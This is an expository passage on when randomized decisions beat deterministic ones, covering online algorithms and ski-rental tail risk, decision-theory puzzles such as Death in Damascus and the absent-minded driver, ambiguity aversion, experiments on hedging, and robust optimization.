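Randomness does not help an agent against an adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if some randomized policy guarantees a ratio c against every such adversary, then some deterministic policy does too. They treat the problem as a game with a finite number of possible answers at each step, which the adversary wins if the agent's cost exceeds c times the ideal cost. If the adversary could force a win, it would beat every deterministic policy that the randomized policy might draw, so the randomized policy could not guarantee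 c on average. Since the randomized policy does guarantee c, the adversary cannot force a win. Whatever the adversary requests first, the agent must therefore have an answer that still leaves the adversary unable to force a win, and the same is true of every later request. A deterministic policy that always gives such an answer never loses, so it also guarantees c.

The proof gives no practical way to find those answers. Ben-David and colleagues cite an extreme case from Deng and Mahajan in which a computer can run a randomized policy with a ratio of 1, but no deterministic program achieves any fixed ratio. Researchers also use the theorem to prove that a deterministic method exists without designing one directly. *Deterministic Online Bipartite Edge Coloring* (2024) presents a simple randomized method for colouring the links of a network as they appear, shows that it withstands adaptive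 adversaries, and concludes that an equally good deterministic method exists.

Randomness can still help against an adaptive online adversary, but only to a limited extent. If a randomized policy has a ratio of c against adaptive online adversaries, and some policy has a ratio of d against oblivious ones, then there is a deterministic policy with a ratio of at most c × d.

The theorem assumes a single agent who sees everything that has happened. *The Scheduler is Very Powerful in Competitive Analysis of Distributed List Accessing* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2018) describes an exception in a system of three computers. Occasionally, the adversary gives a number to one computer and tells the other two only that a new number exists. Each of those two must find it by reading the others' memory, using as few reads as possible. They would need only two reads in total if they knew where to look, but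 the adversary can force any deterministic method to use three.

In the randomized method, each searching computer tosses one coin to choose which memory to read first and another to choose whether to start now or wait two rounds. Waiting can help because the other computer may by then have copied the number into its own memory, so that reading either memory will work. The method averages 2.875 reads, a ratio of 23/16 (about 1.44), compared with 1.5 for the best deterministic method. Boyar and colleagues attribute the difference to the computers' limited knowledge of the whole system's state. The gain is only an eighth of a read, but it shows that the theorem does not always hold for agents who share a task and cannot see what the others have done.

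### The cost of a single run

Randomizing lowers the skier's worst-case average cost, but it can raise tail risk. When buying skis costs twice as much as renting them for a day (B = 2), a skier who always buys on day two never pays more than 1.5 times the ideal cost. A skier who randomizes has a 1/3 chance of paying double the ideal cost in a one-day season. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Randomized Online Bidding with Tail Constraints* (Kraakman, Krekelberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good average is little comfort when the actual outcome is bad.

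The problem remains when skis cost more. Dinitz and colleagues consider a season that ends halfway to the point where total rent would equal the price of skis. The ideal cost is half that price, so anyone who has bought skis by then has paid at least double the ideal. Under the best randomized policy, the probability of this is 1/(√e + 1), or about 37.75 percent. When skis cost 10 days' rent, the policy has a 6 percent chance of buying on day one, which costs ten times the ideal if the season ends that evening.

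The randomizing skier's worst case looks worse as a ratio than as an amount of money. This skier can overspend by at most B − 1, which happens if the season ends on the day of the purchase. The skier who always buys on day B can overspend by the same amount, but only in seasons of at least B days, when the ideal cost is already high. Whether paying ten times the ideal cost for a single day's skiing is a disaster depends on what the costs stand for.

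Many randomized algorithms can be protected against bad luck by running them several times and keeping the best answer. An online agent can't do this because its choices are final. Dinitz and colleagues therefore looked for the policy with the lowest average ratio among those whose chance of exceeding a given ratio stays below a set limit. Tossing a biased coin to choose between the best randomized policy and the deterministic one can meet such a limit, but other policies meet it with a lower average ratio.

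Suppose the skier wants at most a 5 percent chance of paying more than double. A season that ends at time x costs more than double if the skier bought between times 2x − 1 and x. For a season ending at 1/2, that means any purchase since the start, and for one ending at 3/4, any purchase since 1/2. The probability of buying can therefore be at most 5 percent in the first half of the period before time 1, 5 percent in the next quarter, 5 percent in the next eighth, and so on. In each of these early stretches, the best policy puts all 5 percent near the beginning and leaves no chance of buying until the next stretch. The probability density grows exponentially, at twice the rate of the stretch before.

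Small changes to the limit can alter the plan. When skis cost as much as 1,000 days' rent, Dinitz and colleagues calculated that a limit of 19 percent gives five separate periods in which the skier might buy and a limit of 18 percent gives six, although the average ratio changes smoothly. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (Cui and Dinitz, 2025) studies a version in which buying reduces the rent without ending it, as when a factory installs a more efficient machine. With a strict limit on tail risk, several policies can be equally good, and the best ones may have to allow buying even after the total rent would equal the purchase price.

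### Averaging over the worst runs

A limit on the chance of a bad result doesn't account for how bad that result is. Christianson and colleagues instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the cost over the worst fraction w of runs. When w is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as w approaches 0, it approaches the worst single outcome. Reducing w below 1 amounts to giving the adversary some control over the random draw.

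When skis cost 2, the best ratio by this measure is 1 + 1/(3w), as long as w is at least 2/3. In a third of all runs with a one-day season, the skier pays 1 more than necessary, and those runs make up 1/(3w) of the worst share w. The ratio is 4/3 for all runs, 1.42 for the worst 80 percent and 1.5 for the worst two-thirds. Always buying on day two also has a ratio of 1.5, and that deterministic policy is optimal for any smaller share.

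For higher prices, Christianson and colleagues prove that randomizing helps if w is more than about 1.256/ln(B + 1), and that it cannot help if w is at most 1/(2⌊log₂ B⌋ + 1), where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The true threshold is somewhere between the two:

| Price of skis in days' rent | Randomizing helps for the worst share of runs above | Randomizing cannot help at or below |
|---|---|---|
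| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 52% | 14% |
| 100 | 27% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 5.3% |

In continuous time there is no such threshold. Randomizing always helps, but the gain soon becomes too small to matter as the focus narrows to a smaller share of the worst runs. For the worst 10 percent, no randomized policy can achieve a ratio below 1.998, compared with 2 for the deterministic policy.

The gain from randomness can also disappear in problems where randomness helps much more on average. Suppose a seller must accept or refuse each price as it arrives, knowing only that prices will be between 1 and 100. The best deterministic policy accepts the first price above 10 and may earn only a tenth of the best price. A randomized policy reduces the worst-case ratio of the best price to the seller's average earnings from 10 to about 3.6. But Christianson and colleagues show that a seller who cares only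 about the worst half of runs, or any smaller share, should use the deterministic policy. *Risk-Sensitive Online Selection with Bounded Adaptivity* (2025) has since extended this way of measuring risk to other selection and pricing problems.

### A cap that no run may exceed

Randomizing can't help an agent meet a limit that must hold in every run, but it may still lower the average cost within that limit. Dinitz and colleagues calculated the best average ratio for a skier whose ratio must never exceed a given cap. It is about 1.68 with a cap of 3 and 1.75 with a cap of 2.5. Randomizing doesn't help with a cap of 2, because the only deterministic policy that stays within it is to buy exactly when the rent paid equals the price.

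In online bidding, an agent makes larger and larger bids until one reaches an unknown target, and it tries to keep the sum of all its bids small. For example, a programmer might run a search with a time limit and restart it with a longer limit whenever it fails. If the agent doubles its bid each time, the bids add up to at most 4 times the target. The worst case is a target just above one of the bids, and no deterministic policy can guarantee a lower ratio.

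If the agent multiplies all its bids by one random factor between 1 and 2, they still double each time, so no run costs more than 4 times the target. But the unlucky targets now differ from run to run. With the right distribution for the factor, the average ratio is 2/ln 2, or about 2.89, for every target. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the best possible average under a cap of 4, and Kraakman and colleagues proved it independently.

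Without a cap, the best average ratio for bidding is e, about 2.72, which the agent achieves by making each bid e times the previous one instead of twice it. Even then, the ratio never exceeds about 4.30 in any run, and by a formula of Kraakman and colleagues it exceeds 4 in only about 7 percent of runs.

Basiak and colleagues found a similar pattern in line search, in which a searcher on a straight road looks for something at an unknown distance in an unknown direction. The table compares the best ratios in the three problems:

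| Problem | Deterministic | Randomized, with every run capped at the deterministic ratio | Randomized, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski rental | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Online bidding | 4 | 2.89 | 2.72 |
| Line search | 9 | 5.33 | 4.59 |

An agent in bidding or line search can therefore get most of the benefit of randomizing with no risk of doing worse than the deterministic guarantee. Basiak and colleagues also studied a computer that must decide when to acknowledge incoming data packets, and so learns more as they arrive. Their policy does as well under a cap as the best ski-rental policy, but no one yet knows whether a better one exists.

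### Many decisions instead of one

Tail risk matters less to an agent who makes the same kind of decision many times with a new random draw each time. If skis cost 2, the randomizing skier pays about 133 on average over 100 one-day seasons, and the chance of paying more than 150, or 1.5 times the ideal, is about 1 in 5,000. In a single season, the chance of paying more than 1.5 times the ideal is 1 in 3.

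Something similar can happen within one long problem. Komm, Královič and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Online Computation with High Probability Guarantees*, prove that for paging and many related problems, an agent can turn a guarantee about average cost into an almost equally good one that holds with probability close to 1 once the ideal cost is large. Their method restarts the policy with new random draws whenever its cost grows too large, so one unlucky stretch has little effect on the total. The method works only if the agent's current position can add just a limited amount to future costs and the agent can always restart, which a skier who has just bought skis on the last day of the season cannot do.

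## An opponent who predicts the agent, and a driver who forgets

An attacker who watches an airport for weeks learns the police's policy from their past behaviour. Philosophers have imagined a stronger opponent, who can predict a single choice before the agent makes it. Economists have imagined a driver who has no opponent but can still gain from choosing at random because of a bad memory.

### Death in Damascus

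In a puzzle that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo and has written that city in his appointment book. His predictions are extremely reliable, but if she is in the other city, she will live for many more years.

If Death always predicts her decision correctly, the traveller dies whether she decides to stay or to leave. But suppose she lets a fair coin choose the city, and Death can predict that she will toss it but not how it will land. She then survives with probability 1/2 wherever he waits. This is matching pennies again, with an opponent who learns the policy by prediction. A biased coin would do worse than a fair one, because Death would wait in the city it favoured.

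A traveller who goes to Aleppo because a coin landed heads still makes many smaller decisions, and Zollman asks what happens if Death can predict those too. Heads then means certain death, so the traveller will want to toss again, but the next result will be no better. If Death has probability r of predicting these smaller decisions, the traveller's chance of survival falls to (1 − r)/2.

### Whether to pay for the toss

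In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant who charges a small fee for the toss. In his paper "Dicing with Death", he used the story to argue against *causal decision theory*, which rates an action by what it would cause. Its main rival, *evidential decision theory*, rates an action by how well things are likely to go, given that the agent takes it.

Suppose survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the fee is Δ. By the evidential theory, going to either city is worth about 0, because choosing a city is strong evidence that Death is there. The toss is worth 5 − Δ, so the traveller should pay for it.

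According to the causal theory, Death has already chosen a city and nothing she does can affect his choice. If she thinks he is in Aleppo with probability a, staying in Damascus is worth 10a to her and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − a). These values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and paying for the toss is never the best option. This is the averaging argument, applied to an opponent whose position the agent treats as settled. Ahmed concluded that the causal theory is false.

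In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends it. He argues that the story needs an explanation of how Death can predict so much about the traveller but not the coin, and that with such an explanation, it is no longer clear that she should pay.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a different defence, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. A traveller who follows the causal theory cannot settle on a city, because the more she leans towards one, the more she expects to find Death there. She ends up exactly undecided, and something other than reasoning has to break the tie. If Death can't predict that tie-break, her indecision works like a free coin. Schwarz compares the average results:

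| What Death can predict | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's story is the third row. Schwarz argues that the causal theory recommends nothing there, rather than indecision, because whatever the traveller is inclined to do, something else looks better. He suggests that the theory might then rank these unstable options, in which case paying for the toss would come first.

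Other philosophers have not settled the matter. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, found that a recent account of deliberation designed to reconcile the two theories gives no firm answer in cases like this. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, offer a third theory to replace both. The dispute is about how the traveller should reason, but everyone agrees that half the people who toss an unpredictable coin will survive.

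### Predictors who punish randomizing

A predictor who can tell that an agent will toss a coin may be able to punish the agent for it. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a being offers an agent a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1 million if the being predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both.

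Suppose the being predicts whichever choice is more likely. An agent could then take both boxes with probability 0.49, always find the million, and average $1,000,490. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will randomize. Under that rule, the same agent would average $490. The rule also covered an agent who bases the choice on whether the next object it sees is blue.

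Death cannot punish an agent for flipping a coin in this way, because he can wait in only one city and the other is always safe. The seller in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) has more freedom. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. The box the buyer takes therefore holds $3 only a quarter of the time, so a buyer who takes one loses 25 cents on average.

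The causal theory still tells the buyer to buy. At least one box contains money, so the buyer must think that one of them has at least an even chance of holding $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50. Suppose the seller also offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A buyer who follows the causal theory will pay, because they expect to lose 25 cents otherwise, even though refusing both offers would cost nothing.

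If the buyer picks a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, the chosen box holds $3 half the time, and the buyer gains 50 cents on average instead of losing 25. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. A buyer who tosses one then loses the full dollar. The buyer can avoid a loss against either seller by buying nothing, which is a safe deterministic policy of the kind that the traveller in Damascus lacks.

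The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance. This weakens the defense that good reasoners are unpredictable, which a supporter of the causal theory might offer. If she is right only 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A buyer who follows the causal theory still buys, since half of $2.10 is more than $1, and loses about 5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 percent more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people. A deterministic computer program is even more vulnerable, because anyone with a copy of its code can predict it perfectly.

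### A driver who cannot count crossings

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the problem of a driver who has to go straight at one crossing and turn at the next to get home. The crossings look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. In Zollman's version, getting home is worth 3, turning too early 0, and missing both turns 1.

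The driver has only two deterministic policies, because he must do the same thing at both crossings. Always turning is worth 0 and never turning is worth 1. Suppose instead that he turns with probability p, making a new draw at each crossing. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and misses both turns with probability (1 − p)², so his average payoff is

3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p − 2p².

This is highest when p is 1/4, where it equals 9/8.

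Out of 16 typical nights, he gets home on 3, misses both turns on 9 and turns too early on 4. He gains 1/8 on average, but he now gets the worst result on a quarter of nights, which would not happen if he never turned.

Although nobody is trying to outguess the driver, random draws help him because they let him do different things at two crossings he cannot tell apart. Tossing a single coin before he sets off would not help, because he would still do the same thing at both crossings. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that making a new draw at each decision can beat every deterministic policy only when an agent can face the same decision twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart. With other kinds of forgetting, some deterministic policy does at least as well. An organisation can have the same problem as the driver if it gives identical instructions to two employees who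 act one after the other and cannot communicate.

Memory would help the driver far more than randomness does. If he could mark the dashboard after the first crossing, his payoff would rise to 3.

### Changing the plan on the road

The driver knows before he leaves that he will reach a crossing, so he learns nothing new when he reaches one. Yet reaching it seems to give him a reason to change his plan. If he turns with probability 1/4 at each crossing, he reaches the first every night and the second on three nights in four. So 4 in 7 of the crossings he reaches are first crossings and 3 in 7 are second crossings.

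Suppose he uses these odds to choose a new turning probability, for this crossing and any later one. The best choice is now 5/8, which gives an average payoff of about 1.45, compared with 1.29 for keeping to the plan. But he would reason the same way at every crossing, and a driver who always turns with probability 5/8 averages only 0.84, less than he would get by never turning. The only probability he would not want to revise is 1/2, which averages exactly 1, the same as never turning, so he no longer gains anything by randomizing.

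Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that at one crossing the driver controls only what he does there, and must take his behaviour at the other as given. If he turns with probability 1/4 at the other crossing, then turning now and going straight on are both worth 9/7. So is tossing the coin as planned, and he has no reason to do anything else. (Zollman treats the 9/7 from turning at once as a reason to abandon the plan, but seen from the crossing, the plan is worth the same.)

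Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not convinced. They asked why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he may soon be in the same situation. But they accepted that he should commit to the original plan if he can. A driver who could leave the steering to a machine would set it to turn with probability 1/4 and have nothing to reconsider. The disagreement is about whether a driver without such a machine can keep to the plan by reasoning alone.

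### A hidden card instead of a coin

In a game, the agent's move has to be unpredictable only to the opponent. A deterministic policy can achieve this if it depends on something only the agent can see.

Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing*, showed this for poker. In Zollman's simplified version of their game, two players each put $1 in the pot. The responder has a card with a number between 0 and 1 that both players can see. The bettor has a hidden card that is equally likely to be any number in the same range. The bettor may bet $2 or nothing, and the responder must match a bet or give up the pot. If nobody gives up, the higher card wins.

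Suppose the responder's card is 0.6. The bettor should bet with every higher card and bluff with one-third of the lower ones. The bettor then bets with a strong hand in 40 percent of deals and bluffs in 20 percent, so one bet in three is a bluff. When the bettor bets, the responder loses $1 on average whether they match or give up.

The bettor could roll a die to decide when to bluff, but bluffing with every card below 0.2 and betting nothing with cards between 0.2 and 0.6 works just as well. Even a responder who knows this rule cannot tell a bluff from a strong hand, because the shuffle has already randomized the bettor's hidden card. A mannerism that gives away a bluff would defeat both methods.

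Some poker writers suggest that players can also vary their play according to how long they have been at the table or how much money an opponent has. This protects them less well because the opponent can see these things too, so the protection lasts only until the opponent works out the rule.

The game theorist John Harsanyi extended the idea to most games of interest, in a result known as *purification*. In matching pennies, suppose each player has a slight private liking or dislike for showing heads, equally likely to be worth anything from −0.1 to 0.2. Each shows heads only when this value is above a cut-off. In equilibrium, the player who wins when the coins match shows heads about 51 percent of the time and the other about 49 percent, although neither ever randomizes. As the private values shrink towards zero, both figures approach 50 percent. Each player also has a definite reason for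 each move, unlike someone who follows a coin toss. Many game theorists now understand a mixed strategy as a description of what the other players don't know.

None of this would save the traveller in Damascus if Death could predict her moods as well as her plans. She needs to base her choice on a device whose result he can't predict.

### Whether anyone should prefer the coin

Zollman concludes that it is hard to justify strictly preferring a random choice, such as a coin toss, to every action it might select. One reason is that an agent with this preference would want to toss again once the coin had landed. Another is that the agent often wants only the coin's effect on someone else, and would give up the coin if it could get that effect without it.

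If the coin sends the traveller to Aleppo and Death cannot make a new prediction, she has no reason to regret the toss, because her chance of survival is still 1/2 and tossing again would not improve it. But being uncertain about her own journey does not help her. If she could decide on Aleppo in a way Death could not predict, that would be just as good, and she would save the merchant's fee.

The driver is a harder case for Zollman, who calls it perhaps the strongest argument for randomizing among the single-agent cases up to that point. The driver has no opponent to keep guessing and, if Aumann and colleagues are right, nothing to regret at a crossing, because turning and going straight on are worth the same to him there. Still, he could replace the coin with something else that can differ between the two crossings. If a quarter of all cars are red, and each car's colour is independent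 of the last, he could turn whenever the next car he sees is red, which Nozick's being would have counted as randomizing.

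## A traveller who knows the odds only within a range

The forgetful driver benefits from tossing a coin even though nobody is working against him. An agent with a perfect memory may benefit too if it knows the probabilities only within a range, which economists call *ambiguity*. A roll of a fair die involves risk but no ambiguity, because its probabilities are known.

Zollman's traveller must book either a quick trip with a tight connection or a slow, safe one. Her route runs late on 20 percent of days, but the forecast is bad, and in such weather the delay rate can reach 70 percent. Her airline is more reliable than most, though she can't say by how much. She can conclude only that the chance of a delay, d, lies between 0.2 and 0.7. She therefore has no single expected payoff for each flight, and the averaging argument does not apply.

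In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for such cases. The agent finds each action's lowest average payoff across the range of probabilities, then picks the action for which that figure is highest. This *maximin* rule is less pessimistic than an older one of the same name, which ignores probabilities and ranks actions only by their worst possible outcome. Under the older rule, the traveller would always choose the long flight, because a missed connection is the worst outcome.

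Suppose the short flight is worth 1 to her if there is no delay and 0 if there is. Zollman leaves the values of the long flight open. Let it be worth 0.6 if there is a delay, and only 0.2 if there isn't, because she will then reproach herself for not booking the short one. On average, the short flight is worth 1 − d and the long one 0.2 + 0.4d. If she books the short flight with probability p, her average payoff is

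0.2 + 0.8p + (0.4 − 1.4p)d.

When p is 2/7, the last term vanishes and the payoff is 3/7, or about 0.43, whatever the chance of a delay.

| Choice | Average if d = 0.2 | Average if d = 0.7 | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flight | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long flight | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Fair coin | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Short flight with probability 2/7 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

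If the true chance of a delay is 0.2, she gives up 0.37 by choosing the mixture for its guarantee instead of booking the short flight. By the averaging argument, one of the two flights is at least as good as the mixture at every value of d, but she doesn't know which.

Randomizing helps only because which flight is better depends on where d falls within the range. The two are equally good when d is 4/7, or about 0.57. If she knew that d was between 0.2 and 0.5, the short flight would always be better and she would have no reason to randomize. If she knew nothing about d, the guarantee would fall to 0 for the short flight and 0.2 for the long one, but the mixture would still guarantee 0.43.

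The same arithmetic works when the doubt is about values. Zollman imagines a second traveller who knows the odds but cannot decide how to weigh his career, which favours leaving early, against time with his family, which favours leaving late. If he counts any weighting as reasonable, each flight scores 0 at worst, while a fair coin scores 0.5 under every weighting. (An agent may also be unaware of some of its costs, and know only that ordinary behaviour keeps them low.)

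### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

The modern study of ambiguity began with *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). In one of its thought experiments, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player wins a prize for correctly guessing the colour of the ball drawn. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because someone who thinks red has less than an even chance there must think black has more, and should be glad to bet on black. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and have no wish to change.

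Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that such a player can toss a coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, there is a one-half chance that the player bet on it. The chance of winning is therefore one half however the second urn was filled, so nobody should pay to avoid that urn.

Raiffa meant this as a criticism of people who avoid ambiguity. For someone who follows the maximin rule, it is a reason to toss the coin. Betting on a fixed colour in the second urn guarantees nothing, since there may be no balls of that colour, but choosing the colour by coin toss guarantees an even chance of winning.

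An agent who dislikes ambiguity is also hard to tell from one who has settled probabilities if she can flip a coin. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a general result of this kind for agents who can randomize and then stick to the outcome. A traveller who books the short flight with probability 2/7 acts like one who is sure that d is 4/7 and so doesn't care which flight she takes.

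### After the coin lands

Suppose the traveller asks a friend to make the draw and book the flight, and the friend tells her it is the long one. That flight guarantees her an average of 0.28, while the draw guaranteed 0.43 before she knew the result. She would now like to draw again or, failing that, switch to the short flight, which guarantees 0.30. If the draw had given her the short flight, she would not want to switch to the long one, but she would still want to draw again. Zollman notes that several philosophers who accept ranges of probabilities reject the maximin rule for roughly this reason.

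Some economists have answered that it matters when the toss happens. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, points out that Raiffa's reasoning fits a coin tossed after someone has drawn the ball but before the player knows its colour. The ball is then either red or black, and in both cases the coin gives an even chance. If the coin comes first, the player ends up holding an ordinary bet on red, with all its ambiguity, while the ball is still in the urn. Standard theory since the 1960s has included an axiom that makes the two orders equally good. Saito drops it and values a toss made beforehand at

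δ × (the worst case of the mixture) + (1 − δ) × (the average of the actions' worst cases).

For the traveller's 2/7 mixture, the first worst case is 3/7. The second part is 2/7 × 0.30 + 5/7 × 0.28, which is 2/7. Her value for the draw is therefore (2 + δ)/7. This exceeds the short flight's 0.30 when δ is more than 0.1, so she should make the draw in that case and book the short flight outright if δ is lower. With δ at 1 she agrees with Raiffa, and with δ at 0 a draw made beforehand gives her no protection.

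The two parts of the formula correspond to an adversary who knows only the traveller's policy and one who also knows the result of the random draw. The formula for the police guard whose roster sometimes leaked was a weighted average of the same form, but its weight was the actual share of rosters that leaked, whereas δ reflects the traveller's preference.

In the framework Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey set out in 2016, an agent gains nothing from a coin whose result it sees before acting, but it may gain from committing now to an action that depends on a later toss. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models an agent that believes nature has settled some things before the agent moves and will settle the rest afterwards. Randomizing protects this agent only against what nature has already settled.

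For example, suppose a weather front has already either missed the airport or arrived. If it missed, d is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and if it arrived, d is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The short flight guarantees 0.6 if the front missed and 0.3 if it arrived, while the long flight guarantees 0.28 if it missed and 0.4 if it arrived. Booking the short flight with probability 2/7, and the long flight otherwise, guarantees about 0.37 whether or not the front arrived. That is less than Raiffa's 0.43 but more than the 0.30 the traveller can guarantee without a random draw.

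The coin toss does not affect the weather, so at any given d her average payoff from tossing the coin is the same in either order. The dispute is about whether she should reassess her options, as pessimistically as before, once she knows the result of the toss.

### Whether people hedge this way

Kuzmics and colleagues gave 364 students one bet each, which paid $10 if it won. One box held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Students could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also choose a coin, which a fellow student would toss after the draw to decide between green and yellow. The coin wins 50 percent of the time and white wins 49 percent, so nobody who follows the maximin rule should bet on white when the coin is available.

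Some students watched short videos before choosing. One video explained Raiffa's argument, and the other pointed out that nobody can give the probability of winning once the coin has landed. When the coin was not an option, the videos suggested imagining one.

| Videos watched | Bet on white, coin not offered | Bet on white, coin offered | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
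| Raiffa's argument | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Most students did not see the point of the coin until someone explained it. After both videos, far fewer bet on white when the coin was on offer than when they had to imagine it. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that up to 35 percent of people might welcome a device that tosses for them and holds them to the result. However, they had not planned that comparison, and each group had only about 60 students. Nearly a quarter still bet on white when the better option was available. The timing of the toss can't explain this, because they knew it would follow the draw.

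People hedge more readily when the randomness is part of the procedure. In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) had people choose between a bag with one red and one blue chip and a bag with two chips of unknown colours. A win from the unknown bag paid €10.20 instead of €10. When people made a single choice, about half gave up the extra 20 cents and took the known bag. Other groups chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and a die roll decided which bet counted. Taking the unknown bag for both bets is Raiffa's hedge, and only 25 to 29 percent of people in these groups consistently took the known bag.

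Rolling the die before people chose, rather than after the chips were drawn, made no difference. In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the die had determined the bet. Saito's reasoning and Ke and Zhang's both imply that the die should then offer no protection, but people still avoided the bag much less often than those who made a single choice.

An earlier experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler, which Saito describes, found less agreement. Of 35 people who disliked ambiguity, 17 were indifferent to a coin tossed beforehand, and the others were divided between liking and disliking it. Saito's formula can describe all of them because δ can take a different value for each person, including a negative one. But the formula gives no basis for judging who is right.

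### When a random decision reduces risk

Planners in business and engineering use the maximin rule under the name *distributionally robust optimization*. The planner lists every probability distribution that fits the available data, called the *ambiguity set*, and looks for the decision with the best worst-case result across that set (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). Until recently, researchers in this field almost always considered only deterministic decisions. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, asked what they were missing by leaving out randomized ones.

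Their first two theorems concern known probabilities, and say when a deterministic decision is already optimal. A *risk measure* ρ turns an uncertain payoff into a number, with lower numbers for safer payoffs. It is convex if a compromise between payoffs X and Y is never riskier than the average of the two:

ρ(θX + (1 − θ)Y) ≤ θρ(X) + (1 − θ)ρ(Y), for any θ between 0 and 1.

If the measure is convex and the agent can choose any compromise between two available decisions, randomizing cannot help, because the compromise is at least as safe as the lottery. A player who splits a $10 bet evenly between red and black gets $5 for certain, while Raiffa's coin gives $10 or nothing. The theorem extends immediately to ambiguity.

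Often no compromise exists, since a traveller can't board half of each flight. In these cases, the second theorem shows that randomizing still cannot help if, under the measure, a lottery is never safer than the safest decision in it. Expected utility meets this condition, as do variance-based measures and the average of the worst runs. Under the last, a lottery can even be riskier than every decision in it. Suppose action A always loses 1, and action B loses 2 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Over the worst half of runs, each loses 1 on average, but choosing between them with a fair coin loses 1.25.

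Some measures in regular use fail the test. One is the *semi-variance* minus the average payoff. To find the semi-variance, a manager squares each shortfall below the average, counts better results as zero, and takes the mean. Delage and colleagues apply this measure to a manager who must pick one of five projects, each equally likely to turn out well or badly. These are the three that matter most, in millions of dollars:

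| Choice | Possible values | Average | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.45 or 0.59 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| Project 2 | 0.04 or 1.79 | 0.92 | −0.53 |
| Project 4 | −0.10 or 5.39 | 2.65 | 1.13 |
| Project 1 with probability 81%, otherwise project 4 | Any of the four above | 0.92 | −0.69 |

Project 2 is the best single choice, but a lottery over two worse projects beats it because the measure compares each result with the average of the whole gamble. The bad result of project 4 is 2.75 below that project's own average but only 1.02 below the lottery's, and squaring magnifies the difference. Project 4 is no safer than before, and the lottery has a 9.5 percent chance of losing $100,000, which cannot happen with project 1 or project 2.

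Like the traveller, the manager can have a reason to ignore the result of the draw. If the draw selects project 1, switching to project 2 would lower the risk from −0.52 to −0.53. To prevent switching, Delage and colleagues suggest announcing the plan in advance, having a third party make the draw, or signing a contract with a penalty for backing out. They accept that some people will prefer to abandon any risk measure that creates this incentive to switch.

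When the probabilities are ambiguous, randomizing can be safer under almost every risk measure. The proof uses an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, loses $1 if the ball drawn has that colour, and wins $1 otherwise. Any fixed choice might be certain to lose, because every ball might be that colour. A player who picks the colour at random loses with probability 1/K, however the urn was filled. For any risk measure that is based on the worst distribution and meets a mild continuity condition, there is some number of colours at which the random choice is strictly safer. The theorem does not establish how common such problems are.

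The gain from randomising can be large. Delage and colleagues suppose that the odds for the five projects can be badly wrong for one project, or slightly wrong for several, but not badly wrong for all. The best single project then guarantees an average of $0.50 million, while a lottery over projects 3, 4 and 5 guarantees an average of $1.48 million. The lottery guarantees more because, if the odds are badly wrong for one project, the manager will probably have drawn another.

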